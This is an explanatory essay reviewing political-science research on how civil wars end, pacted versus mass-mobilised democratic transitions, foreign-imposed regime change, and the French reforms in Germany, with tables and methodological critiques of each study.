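### Victory or settlement?

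A related dispute concerns how civil wars should end. Since 1990, governments and mediators have mostly preferred negotiated settlements. *Ending Civil Wars* (Toft 2010) argues that victories, especially rebel victories, have kept the peace better than settlements have. Its data cover civil wars from 1940 onwards that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that resumed |
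|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

Toft argues that rebels start with no army, treasury or recognition, so they can win only by building a capable organisation and attracting popular support, both of which help them govern afterwards. A settlement leaves two armed sides, and either can use the pause to rearm.

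The numbers are so small that if two fewer settlements had failed, settlements would have done about as well as victories overall. The wars that ended in a settlement had also already lasted longer, 173 months on average against 66 for those that ended in victory. Wars that neither side can win are more likely to lead to negotiations, and they may be more likely to resume however they end. Toft controls for deaths, territory and ethnic or religious identity, and still finds that victory lowers the chance of renewed war by 24 percentage points relative to other endings. These controls may not capture how evenly matched the two sides were.

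Other researchers reply that whether a settlement lasts depends on its terms and who enforces it. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's finding that settlements that promise power-sharing are more likely to last. Researchers disagree about which kind of power-sharing matters. One study Caplan cites favours regional autonomy and proportional representation in the army over pacts between leaders, and another finds that including every rebel group does not necessarily bring lasting peace.

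The evidence for outside enforcement is stronger. *Civil War Termination* (2013) cites Barbara Walter's argument that civil wars almost never end in a settlement unless a third party strongly guarantees it. The political scientist Page Fortna found that peacekeepers halve the risk of a return to war. In *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works* (Legatis, 2011), Fortna explains that peacekeepers give each side more to lose from renewed fighting and ease its fears about the other's intentions, even though United Nations missions are often short of money and staff. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review of the field, describes a strong association between the two across many studies.

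These findings are compatible with Toft's. If peacekeepers halve the risk, a settlement that would otherwise fail a quarter of the time would do about as well as a victory. Mediators can arrange for peacekeepers but not for a rebel victory, and governments won 48 of the 81 wars that ended in victory. Toft proposes settlements that reward compliance and credibly threaten whoever breaks them, with more attention to reforming the army and police, rather than letting wars run their course.

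Toft also claims that rebel victories are better for democracy, which would count against a sharp division between durability and quality. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), countries where rebels won averaged about −5 when the war began and more than two points higher twenty years after it ended. Countries with negotiated settlements gained nearly five points within five years but were about six points below their starting level after twenty.

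The long-run figure for settlements deserves little weight. Two-thirds of the settlements date from the 1990s and the data stop in 2002, so only the few wars settled by about 1982 could be tracked for twenty years. Even with the gain after rebel victories, the average country remains well within the authoritarian range.

Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels won in 1986. They gave government posts to former rivals, took enemy soldiers into their army and set up village councils that included every adult. Income per head rose from 58 per cent of its level at independence to 80 per cent by 1997. Museveni also banned rival parties until 2005, and was still president and resisting term limits when Toft's article appeared.

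## Do elite bargains work better than mass movements?

Toft studied settlements that ended wars, but the best-known theory of negotiated change concerns countries that mostly avoided war. In the 1980s and 1990s Guillermo O'Donnell, Philippe Schmitter, Terry Karl and Samuel Huntington argued that democracy is most likely to emerge when moderates in the regime strike a deal with moderates in the opposition. The usual example was Spain, where reformers from Franco's regime agreed terms with the opposition after he died in 1975. Other researchers give more credit to protesters and strikers, and add that deals between leaders often leave the old elite with privileges that voters can't remove.

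### Why opponents would settle

McFaul's *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2002) sets out the theory of pacts before arguing against it. The theory divides the rulers into hard-liners, who want to keep power by force, and soft-liners, who will accept some opening. It divides the opposition into moderates and radicals. A pact is a deal between the soft-liners and the moderates. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought it needed to keep some subjects off the agenda, share the benefits proportionally, and limit the influence of everyone outside the negotiations.

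In Latin America and southern Europe, negotiators kept property off the agenda more often than any other subject, because business owners who expected a new majority to take their wealth would have had good reason to support a coup. They excluded outsiders because of the same worry. Karl wrote in 1990 that no stable democracy had yet come from a transition in which mass actors took control, even briefly, from the traditional ruling classes.

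Rulers and opponents can make such a deal without believing in democracy, as long as they are evenly matched. Suppose control of the state is worth 100 to each side and each would lose 20 by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both do better with an equal share worth 50. If the rulers have a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 90 − 20 = 70 to them, and they will refuse an equal share.

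The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that the terms of a bargain are better when the parties don't know who will win the coming elections. Lambach and colleagues gave the same explanation for the limits on executives after nonviolent movements.

Guo and Stradiotto's *Democratic Transitions Modes and Outcomes* provides the broadest statistical support, using data on democratic transitions since 1900. It compares cooperative transitions, in which the opposition and the incumbents work together on a peaceful change, with transitions in which incumbents kept control, the old regime collapsed, or foreign powers brought about the change. Democracies that began cooperatively lasted longer and scored higher on measures of quality.

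But dictators who agree to negotiate may differ from those who refuse. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz argue that party and military regimes negotiate their exit more readily than one-man dictatorships do, because party members and officers can expect some protection and a career afterwards. These regimes also tend to leave more room for an organised opposition, which could help a later democracy survive regardless of how it began.

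A dataset of democratic transitions leaves out negotiations that never produced a democracy, but someone deciding whether to open talks would want to know about those too. *Preconditions for pacted transitions* compares 45 attempts at negotiation since 1974. Of these, 29 led to democratisation, seven produced an agreement without democracy, and nine broke down.

### When neither side is stronger

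The collapse of communism gave McFaul 28 new cases, and most of them contradicted the theory. He measured the balance of power by the first elections with real opposition, held around 1989 to 1992. If either the communists or the anticommunists won more than 60 per cent, he counted that side as dominant. Otherwise he counted the two as balanced. He adjusted a few cases where the balance shifted soon after the vote. He then compared this balance with each country's type of regime in 2000, based on Freedom House's ratings.

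| Balance of power at the transition | Democracy in 2000 | Partial democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers dominant | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Roughly balanced | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Old regime dominant | 1 | 1 | 5 |

According to pact theory, the countries where the old regime and the opposition were evenly matched should have done best. Of these, only Bulgaria and Mongolia were full democracies by 2000. The quickest and most stable democracies, such as Estonia and the Czech Republic, emerged where the opposition was strong enough to dictate the rules.

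Poland and Hungary look like exceptions because both held formal talks, but McFaul argues that the deals barely lasted once each side learned how strong it was. Solidarity swept the seats it could contest in June 1989, and Poland never again held an election with reserved seats. Hungary's Communists won only one constituency, even though they got the electoral law and timetable they wanted.

Stalemate between evenly matched sides can fail to produce a lasting bargain. In Russia, Soviet reformers and the opposition around Boris Yeltsin came close to agreement twice, first on an economic programme in 1990 and then on the division of powers between Moscow and the republics. Hard-liners attempted a coup in August 1991, before the second agreement took effect. Two years later, Yeltsin's conflict with new opponents also ended in violence. Tajikistan's rulers could have shared power with a regional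 opposition of similar strength but tried to restore their own control. Civil war had killed fifty thousand people by the end of the first year of independence.

The earlier arithmetic explains why this can happen. Two evenly matched sides will settle if both know they are evenly matched. But if each side believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each values a fight at 80 − 20 = 60, and no division of 100 can give both sides 60. McFaul makes the same point by citing the war historian Geoffrey Blainey, who remarked that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. The uncertainty that Przeworski hoped would produce fair rules can therefore produce a war instead.

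McFaul's table supports the conclusion that imbalance helped when the stronger side was committed to democracy, but not that imbalance is good in general. Of the nineteen countries with lopsided transitions of either kind, ten were democracies by 2000 and five were dictatorships. Most of the countries with balanced transitions ended up somewhere in between. A lopsided transition is therefore riskier for someone who doesn't know which side will win.

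Cause and effect also partly overlap, because a country where the opposition could win 60 per cent in 1990 already had competitive elections and an organised opposition, which are a large part of democracy. McFaul accepts that geography and history influenced the balance of power but doubts that they explain the results by themselves, since Poland had much the same culture and neighbours a century earlier but did not become a democracy.

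He needs two more factors to explain the cases that don't fit his account. Border disputes held back Armenia, Georgia and Bosnia, where the challengers had won. Romania and Bulgaria did better than expected because they were seeking to join the European Union and NATO.

Ten years is also a short time for judging whether a democracy is stable. McFaul counted Hungary as a success, but Freedom House downgraded it to "partly free" in 2019, after a later governing party had used a two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution.

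### Longer campaigns and longer-lived democracies

Huntington claimed in 1984 that mass movements had seldom, if ever, founded democracies that lasted. Mohammad Ali Kadivar (2018) tested this claim in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies*, using 112 young democracies in 80 countries from 1960 to 2010. The longer an unarmed mobilisation had gone on before the transition, the longer the democracy tended to survive.

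Bayer and colleagues had already linked nonviolent campaigns to democratic survival, but Kadivar's emphasis on how long campaigns last suggests a different explanation. A revolt that wins within two weeks can manage with crowds and a few well-known figures. A campaign that goes on for years has to find leaders, raise money and keep its members together under repression. Kadivar argues that the resulting organisations supply the new democracy with experienced leaders, connect the government to the public, and can resist the government if it oversteps.

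South Africa is his main case. The United Democratic Front, founded in 1983, brought together hundreds of community groups, churches and student bodies against apartheid, and the trade union federation COSATU followed in 1985. By the first democratic election in 1994, the country had been through a decade of strikes, boycotts and local organising. Many of the new government's politicians came from these organisations, which gave the African National Congress ties to civil society. The organising also left groups capable of opposing the party.

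A more recent episode in South Korea fits this account. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) describe organised labour as critical to the country's original transition to democracy. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions joined political parties and civic groups within hours to mobilise a general strike against him. Others also helped defeat the attempt, so we can't tell from this episode how much the unions contributed.

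Kadivar's result, like Bayer and colleagues', could still reflect earlier conditions. Strong unions and churches help sustain a long campaign, and they would help protect any new democracy. His sample also includes only countries that became democratic, so it leaves out long campaigns that ended in defeat and can't show whether a movement should hold out for longer.

### What people remember

If taking part in a transition gives people a stake in democracy, they should value democracy more afterwards. Olar and Neundorf (2024), in *Winds of change*, tested this with surveys of nearly 500,000 people in 78 countries, mostly from 1995 to 2015. Respondents said how far they agreed that democracy, whatever its problems, is the best form of government, and Olar and Neundorf put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

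They classified 36 countries as having had a "citizen-centred" transition, in which an election or popular uprising ended the dictatorship, and 14 as having had an "elite-centred" one. The remaining 28 were established democracies. The elite-centred group includes coups and insurgencies as well as pacts, so its results don't measure the effect of pacts alone.

The first of Olar and Neundorf's two methods compares people who were at least 15 at the time of their country's transition with younger people in the same countries and everyone in the established democracies, adjusting for age, education and national conditions. People who had lived through an elite-centred transition scored 1.8 points lower than this comparison group, while those who had lived through a citizen-centred one scored about the same. When the comparison includes only countries that had a transition, the first group scored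 1.0 points lower and the second 0.9 points higher.

The second method is a difference-in-differences design, which allows for the possibility that older generations are more attached to democracy everywhere. It compares the gap between older and younger people in new democracies with the same gap in established democracies. The older group is those who were at least 15 in 1989.

| Type of country | Older generation's score minus younger generation's | Difference from established democracies |
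|---|---|---|
| Established democracy | +4.2 | – |
| Citizen-centred transition | +0.1 | −4.1 |
| Elite-centred transition | −2.4 | −6.6 |

By this measure, both kinds of transition reduce support for democracy, and the reduction is about 60 per cent larger for elite-centred transitions. The two methods therefore give different results on whether a citizen-centred transition raises support, lowers it or has no effect. Their estimates of the difference between the two types are much closer, at about two points in the first method and two and a half in the second. For comparison, support is about six points higher among people with a university degree than among those with primary schooling or less.

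The negative figures in the second method don't necessarily mean that the transitions themselves put people off. The older generation in a new democracy also grew up under a dictatorship, unlike the older generation in an established democracy. Olar and Neundorf acknowledge this and put more weight on the difference between the two types of transition. That comparison is safer, although the two types could follow different kinds of dictatorship. Their results hold when they control for the type of the previous regime and how long it lasted.

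The classification is a bigger problem. Olar and Neundorf code each transition by the event that finally ended the dictatorship, so many negotiated transitions that finished with an election, including those in Poland, Chile and Brazil, count as citizen-centred. Their main example of an elite pact is Venezuela in 1958, yet they list Venezuela as citizen-centred. They also list Colombia that way, although two parties there agreed in the late 1950s to alternate in the presidency.

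Splitting the two types further shows that the advantage of citizen-centred transitions comes from elections, some of which followed a deal between elites. By the first method, people who had lived through a transition by election were slightly more supportive of democracy than the comparison group. Those who had lived through a popular uprising were about a point less supportive, or no different when only countries with transitions are compared. Civil war had the most negative effect, lowering support by around three points.

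Longer exposure to protest did not raise support either, and slightly lowered it in some versions of the analysis. The long campaigns Kadivar describes are therefore unlikely to protect democracy by winning over the general public, though this finding is compatible with his own explanation, which depends on organisations. The surveys cover only countries that were democratic at the time, so they leave out citizens of new democracies that had already collapsed.

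### What a deal can cost

Venezuela's pact achieved much of what its makers wanted. The dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fell in January 1958 after a military revolt and a general strike. That October the three main non-communist parties signed the Punto Fijo pact. They promised to respect the result of the coming election, govern together whoever won, and follow a common programme. They left out the Communists, who had helped bring down the dictator.

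Venezuela's democracy survived for four decades, while the military took power in much of South America. But two parties came to dominate, and the same circle of leaders took turns in government. Olar and Neundorf say that these arrangements shut most citizens out, and that disillusionment with them allowed Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, to win the presidency in 1998 and turn the country into an autocracy.

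The pact was probably not the only cause. Oil money had made it easy to keep many groups satisfied, and Venezuelan incomes had been falling for most of two decades when Chávez won. A more open party system would also have struggled with falling incomes, although it might have given angry voters other parties to choose from. Karl, who helped develop the theory of pacts, came to think that they can lock in undemocratic practices and so hold back a fuller democracy later.

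In Venezuela, most of the parties that made the pact had opposed the fallen dictator, but the risk of entrenchment is greater when the outgoing rulers write the rules themselves. Many new democracies inherit a constitution that the previous regime designed to protect its members and their wealth. Pinochet's appointed senators and electoral law are typical examples. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), which uses data going back to 1800, Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo find that democracies with such constitutions redistribute less than those that start with rules of their own.

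Chile is one of their main cases. After Pinochet lost the 1988 plebiscite, the regime and the opposition agreed on amendments to his 1980 constitution, and voters approved them in 1989. The amendments lifted the ban on Marxist parties and added elected seats to the senate, but most of the protections for the old regime remained.

Chile took a generation to remove some of the rules that Pinochet had left. It kept its appointed senators until a reform in 2005, and parliament replaced the electoral law only in 2015. After mass protests in 2019, the parties agreed to let voters decide on a new constitution. Voters rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023, so the much-amended 1980 constitution stayed in force. By then it survived partly because the alternatives were unpopular and partly because of the obstacles to change that Pinochet had created.

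It is hard to judge whether Chile's opposition conceded too much. The army did not retake power, and democracy lasted. If the opposition had refused the terms in 1988, it might have won better ones later, or Pinochet might have stayed in power.

### Pressure and negotiation

The two camps often describe the same events. Ahlquist and Ntounias list Spain, Brazil, Uruguay, Poland, South Africa and South Korea as transitions in which organised labour was critical. Several of these are also standard examples of a pact. South Africa is Kadivar's example of a mass movement, but Olar and Neundorf code it as elite-centred because regime insiders and their opponents settled the final step. Olar and Neundorf also code Latvia and Lithuania as elite-centred, although McFaul describes crowds at the barricades in 1991 who would not let their leaders negotiate.

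Much of the disagreement is therefore about which stage of a transition to count. In the earlier example, rulers with a 90 per cent chance of winning had no reason to share power. A movement that can stop the factories lowers those odds. It also shows the rulers how strong their opponents are, so they are less likely to make a ruinous misjudgement. The strike thus creates the conditions for a bargain, which is safer for the rulers than fighting.

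The evidence on failed talks supports the same conclusion. *Preconditions for pacted transitions* examines 45 negotiations. Democratisation followed all 16 that included trade unions and 13 of the other 29. Unions can make credible threats because strikes damage the economy and are harder to suppress than street protests. They can also make credible promises because their hierarchy can hold members to an agreement and they usually still exist a few years later.

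That record is striking, but success here means only that a democracy index rose enough within three years. Sudan counts as a success for its 1985 transition, even though a coup ended its democracy in 1989. Unions strong enough to win a role in the talks may also be a sign of a society where the talks would have gone well without them.

The camps do conflict over mass participation. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought a pact should restrict the participation of outsiders, and Karl doubted that democracy could survive a transition in which the masses took control. The postcommunist cases show that it can, but they may not settle the matter for countries with large private fortunes. Under communism the state owned most of the economy, so no class of landowners or industrialists could support a coup when a popular movement won. Latin America had such a class, so theorists reasonably feared a coup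 and recommended caution. But the union results suggest that organised workers can take part in negotiations without wrecking the deal.

How long a concession lasts seems to depend on whether ordinary elections can undo it. Poland's pact reserved seats for the Communists in only one parliament, and they lost their remaining leverage once voters showed how little support they had. McFaul suggests that a similar pact in 1981, when the Soviet Union still threatened to intervene, would have included stronger guarantees that might have lasted a long time. Pinochet's opponents also won their first free election, in 1989, but his electoral law kept them from changing the constitution on their own.

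## Do institutions imposed from outside take root?

Pinochet's electoral law lasted partly because Chile's right had reason to defend it. When a foreign power rewrites another country's institutions, there may be no one there with a reason to defend them. The foreign power can overthrow the government, but its troops will eventually leave, and the new institutions then depend on people who had little say in them. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Allies occupied them in 1945, but in Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in 2021 as American forces withdrew after twenty years.

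### Seventy imposed changes of regime

*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examines seventy cases from the twentieth century in which one state overthrew another's government. A case counts if a foreign government removed the country's effective leader by force or coercion and the country remained formally sovereign afterwards. This includes American-backed coups, like the one in Iran in 1953, as well as full invasions.

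If interveners mostly choose poor and divided countries, democracy will seldom follow even if the intervention itself does no harm. Downes and Monten therefore used matching, as Bayer and colleagues did for protest campaigns, to compare the targets with similar countries that had no intervention. The targets made little democratic progress compared with those countries and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by dictatorships.

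The intervener's approach made some difference. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten report that democracy was least likely when the intervener replaced only the leader. Leaders installed by a foreign power often lack broad support at home, so they have good reason to avoid free elections. Democracy was more likely when interveners sponsored elections or built other democratic institutions, but only in countries that were already economically developed, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

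The evidence that building institutions helps is weaker than it first appears. Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26* that institution-building has a strong positive association with democracy across all 6,618 observations in the data. Among matched countries, the association is significant only at the 10 per cent level, short of the standard researchers usually require. This may be because interveners try to build democracy mainly where it is easier. But matching also discards most of the data, which makes any estimate less certain, so the weaker result does not show that institution-building fails.

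With so few cases, classification matters a great deal. In *Correspondence: Reevaluating Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* (2013), to which Downes and Monten also contributed, the political scientist William Nomikos challenged the study by reclassifying some cases as "foreign-imposed democratization" and estimating their effect separately. The distinction is reasonable, because installing a friendly dictator doesn't test whether outsiders can create democracy. But it could make intervention look more successful than it is if researchers infer the intervener's aims from the results. Restored democracies are also hard to classify. The Allies returned elected governments to power in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but Downes and Monten argue that these cases provide little evidence about whether outsiders can create democracy where it did not exist before.

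Peceny instead objects that the definition leaves out interventions that never removed a leader. These include the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in Bosnia, and American pressure on allied governments in El Salvador and the Philippines. Several countries became democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions, so adding such cases might make outside involvement look better. Adding failed attempts to overthrow governments, as in Angola, would make it look worse. Peceny thinks these changes might roughly cancel out but says we cannot be sure.

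Even on the more favourable reading, the policy is limited because weak, poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

### Leaders who answer to two masters

Imposed regime change may carry worse risks than a failure to democratise. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes extends the analysis to about 120 regime changes since 1816. He finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely and do not reduce conflict between the intervener and the target. According to the book, about a third of targets had a civil war within ten years. His earlier essay, *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, had put the figure at more than 40 per cent.

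Downes's first explanation is that a defeated army may scatter and keep fighting. After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, Pol Pot and many of his fighters escaped to the jungle and fought on for a decade. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) relays Downes's point that Iraq's army had already disintegrated during the invasion when Paul Bremer, the American administrator, disbanded it in 2003. Many people blame the insurgency on Bremer's decision, and Downes thinks it did make things worse. A ruler whom foreigners have just installed may have neither a reliable army nor a committed party from which to build one. The Bolsheviks also began without a reliable army, but they had such a party.

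The second explanation is that the new leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and the public. Suppose policies run from 0, the patron's ideal, to 10, the public's ideal. If the patron will remove any leader who goes above 4, and the public will revolt against any leader who stays below 6, no policy is safe. If the patron will instead tolerate anything up to 7, policies between 6 and 7 are safe.

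Guatemala's rulers had little such freedom. The United States helped overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz in 1954, and the governments it supported afterwards reversed his land reform, which had given peasants land taken from large landholders such as the United Fruit Company. President Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes then angered many army officers by letting the CIA train Cuban exiles in Guatemala. A rebellion in November 1960 began a civil war that lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people.

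Venezuela's acting leader, Delcy Rodríguez, faced the same problem after American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Donald Trump's warning that she would pay "a very big price" if she did not do what was right. Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026) notes Downes's suggestion at the time that the operation might prove to be a decapitation, which is the kind of intervention with the worst record, rather than a full change of regime.

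Some of the countries in Downes's data were already close to civil war, so not all of the later violence is due to the intervention. Downes uses statistical controls to allow for this, but the political scientist James Lee Ray questions his choice of controls. Ray argues that researchers should not control for things the regime change itself caused, because doing so can hide part of its effect. Controlling for party rule may cause the same problem in studies of revolutions. If Downes made this mistake, his estimates would be too low.

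### What the occupiers added in West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan had all three conditions that Downes and Monten identify. Both had industrial economies and little ethnic or linguistic division. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 until Hitler took over, and Japan had governments led by political parties for much of the 1920s.

These conditions were not sufficient, since democracy had already collapsed in both countries. East Germany shared West Germany's language, industrial past and experience of democracy, but its Soviet occupiers set up a communist dictatorship that lasted until 1989. Favourable conditions therefore allowed democracy to survive in West Germany, but the occupier's choices strongly influenced whether Germans got a democracy.

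In Japan and West Germany, the occupiers disbanded the army, removed the leaders who might have restored the old regime, and stayed long enough to see new institutions working. They controlled the drafting of the constitution more in Japan than in West Germany. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946 because they found the Japanese government's draft too conservative, and the Japanese parliament then debated and amended it. In West Germany, the Allies set conditions and had to approve the result, but German politicians wrote the constitution, known as the Basic Law. Both documents lasted, so a constitution can last even when foreigners draft it.

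Iraq suggests that effort achieves little without favourable conditions. The United States occupied the country and sponsored elections, but the invasion set off a conflict between Sunni and Shia Muslims that made it hard to share power. Downes and Monten note in a policy brief that a decade of war had left Iraq barely more democratic than before, by measures such as Freedom House's. The war had also killed about 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

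The occupiers of West Germany and Japan were also lucky that both countries feared the Soviet Union. This fear gave both governments their own reason to stay close to Washington, so their leaders could satisfy Washington without appearing to betray their voters. In the terms of the earlier example, these leaders had a wide range of safe policies.

### French rule in Germany

The most systematic evidence that imposed institutions can do lasting good comes from the much earlier French occupations after 1792, which imposed the laws of the Revolution on neighbouring countries. In the parts of Germany they controlled, the French abolished serfdom and the guilds that restricted entry to trades, began to dismantle feudal landholding, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law.

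Edmund Burke warned in 1790 against pulling down institutions that had served a society tolerably well for ages. Thomas Paine replied that the old order was so deeply rooted that only a complete revolution could remove it. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson took up this dispute in a 2009 working paper on the economic effects of French rule, published in 2011 as *The Consequences of Radical Reform*.

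"The Consequences of Radical Reform" compares 19 German territories, eight of which spent between three and 19 years under French control. The main analysis uses the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, because feudal obligations were stronger to the east. Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson argue that France chose where to expand for defensive and ideological reasons rather than for a region's economic promise, so the occupation resembles an experiment. Their main measure of prosperity is the share of people living in towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants.

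| Year | Urban share, French-ruled territories (%) | Urban share, other territories west of the Elbe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 8.0 |

The French-ruled territories had grown no faster than the others by 1850, but they pulled ahead afterwards. In the main regression, 19 years of French rule is associated with a share of people living in cities about 12 percentage points higher by 1900.

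To find out whether the reforms were responsible, Acemoglu and Cantoni built an index of four of them: the civil code, the abolition of serfdom, the reform of landholding and the abolition of guilds. The index is the average number of years that the four reforms had been in force. In Brunswick, for example, the reforms had been in force for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years by 1850, which gives an index of 16.

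Simply comparing this index with urban growth could mislead, because some states reformed by choice and may have done so because they were already prospering. The study therefore uses a two-stage estimate:

1. The first stage predicts each territory's index from how long the French ruled it and how much time had passed since 1800.
2. The second stage tests whether the predicted index goes with a higher urban share. This uses only the part of reform that French rule accounts for, and ignores reforms that states chose for other reasons.

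By this method, ten extra points on the index raise the urban share by about 2.9 percentage points. The Rhineland scored 100 in 1900, while the western territories that the French did not rule averaged 54. That 46-point difference would account for about 13 percentage points of urban share.

The calculation assumes that French rule affected later growth only through the reforms. A statistical test did not reject this assumption, but it works by comparing estimates based on French rule at different dates. If the French happened to occupy places with better prospects, all of those estimates would be wrong in the same direction, and the test could fail to detect the error.

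### How much of the result survives?

In *The French Revolution and German Industrialization* (2016), Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley disputed the data behind the study's reform index and found it implausible that reforms from around 1800 would take fifty years to show effects.

The index is crude. It counts from the date of a law, but many of the land laws only let peasants buy their way out of feudal dues, typically for 20 to 25 times the annual payment, so a farm might still owe the old dues for many years. Serfdom had already disappeared in practice from most of western Germany, so abolishing it there was largely symbolic. Errors like these damage the two-stage estimate but not the simpler comparison of urban growth in places with more and less French rule, which does not use the reform dates.

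Acemoglu and Cantoni offer a reasonable explanation for the delay. War and French requisitions did harm at first, and the freedom to start a business mattered most once industrial technology had spread to the continent, in the second half of the century. The timing partly supports them, since the gap widened mostly between 1850 and 1875, while many unoccupied states still had guilds. But the two-stage estimate leaves this explanation out, because it assumes that a year of reform had the same effect in 1820 as in 1880. By 1850 the Rhineland already had about three-quarters of the lead on the index that it would have in 1900, but still no extra urban growth.

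A long delay also leaves more time for other causes to affect the outcome, most obviously coal. Excluding the Ruhr, the best-known coal region, changes the estimates little, but the Rhineland had other coalfields near Aachen and Saarbrücken.

The simpler comparison also has weaknesses. The effect after 1800 is borderline statistically significant when territories are weighted by population. When they are weighted equally, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance nearly half the time. The Rhineland probably accounts for much of the population-weighted result, because it had the largest population in the sample and, with the much smaller Palatinate, the longest period of French rule.

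The result also depends on measuring growth in percentage points. Between 1850 and 1900, the urban share grew by a factor of about 2.9 in both groups. The French-ruled territories gained more points because they started from a higher level. Much of that lead had appeared by 1800, before most of the reforms could have had much effect. Acemoglu and Cantoni adjust for urban share in 1750, when the two groups were still nearly equal.

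There is still no sign that radical reform from outside did the lasting economic damage that Burke's argument would predict. The positive effects, however, are significant only in some versions of the analysis, as Acemoglu and Cantoni themselves say. The reforms plausibly helped the Rhineland to industrialise, but 13 territories are too few to establish this.

### Who defended the new order?

Writing for VoxEU, Acemoglu and Cantoni explain that many reforms fail because someone soon reverses them in practice. If a government abolishes the guilds but leaves the old families in charge of the courts and the town council, those families can restore their privileges by other means. They suggest that the French reforms worked because they attacked several sources of privilege at once, which left the old elites too weak to reverse them. The economists see the same pattern in postwar Germany and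 Japan, but acknowledge that they have no evidence that this explanation is right.

Their own index allows a partial test, because several territories spent the same length of time under French rule and then came under different rulers.

| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | Reform index in 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | 50 |
| Province of Saxony | 6 | Prussia | 33 |
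| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | 28 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | 16 |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Old dynasty | 15 |
| Prussia east of the Elbe | 0 | Prussia | 27 |
| Baden | 0 | Own dynasty | 34 |

The returning dynasties in Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel undid most of the reforms, so six years of French rule had not removed the old elites' power to do so. Westphalia kept more of the reforms, but its score is almost the same as that of the Prussian provinces that the French never ruled in this way. Prussia was making its own reforms, partly in response to the French threat, and might well have brought similar laws to Westphalia without French rule. Baden, which the French never occupied, scored higher than both Westphalia and those Prussian provinces.

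The Rhineland is the best example of imposed institutions that lasted. When French rule ended, its largest part passed to Prussia, but a new local elite that owed its position to the reforms fought successfully to keep the French civil and commercial codes. This elite had 19 years under the French to establish itself, and many of the region's former rulers had no state to return to, because Napoleon's reorganisation of Germany had abolished the church territories. The length of French rule, the absence of the old rulers and the new elite's interests all favoured the reforms, but we cannot tell from one region which mattered most.

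Weakening the old elite is not enough for imposed institutions to take root, because a group that has lost everything may fight. In Iraq, former soldiers from Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party fought to restore Sunni rule. West Germany and Japan kept more of their old elites than the comparison with France implies. Most of Japan's civil service stayed in place, and Nobusuke Kishi, a minister in the wartime government, became prime minister in 1957. West Germany rehired many former Nazi officials into public jobs in the 1950s. This was hard to defend morally, but it gave people who might have opposed the new order a career within it.

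Wider support for the new institutions came later. In 1951, most West Germans still told pollsters that Germany had been best off under the Kaiser or in the early years of Nazi rule. The Federal Republic became popular over the next two decades, as incomes rose and elections became routine. In Japan, the occupation's land reform turned most tenant farmers into owners, who then had property to lose if the old landlords returned. In Guatemala, by contrast, American-backed rulers took land back from peasants.

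An imposed order seems to last when enough local people come to benefit from it before the foreign power leaves. This is easier when the country is wealthy, has governed itself before, and faces foreign demands that its leaders can accept. But an order can win this support without being democratic. The Rhineland's merchants defended a commercial code under a Prussian monarchy, and they kept good business laws but did not gain a say in choosing their government.

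## Does a rushed transition do lasting damage?

The Rhineland's reforms had 19 years to become established, but after a civil war or the fall of a dictatorship, governments often hold elections, free prices or write a constitution within a year or two. Early elections after a civil war make renewed fighting more likely, mainly where the former warring sides still have armies. After communism, the European countries that freed their markets quickly mostly did well, though rapid privatisation may have caused deaths. There is little direct evidence on whether drafting a constitution quickly makes it worse.

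### Voting soon after a civil war

Angola's government and the UNITA rebels made peace in May 1991 and held an election sixteen months later, when both still had soldiers under arms. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second in the presidential vote, rejected the result and went back to war. Apart from a pause in the 1990s, the fighting continued until 2002.

Brancati and Snyder (2013), in *Time to Kill*, tested whether early elections generally carry this risk. They collected data on the elections that followed civil wars between 1945 and 2008 and used matching to separate the effect of timing from other causes of renewed war. Countries that held their national elections later were significantly less likely to have another civil war.

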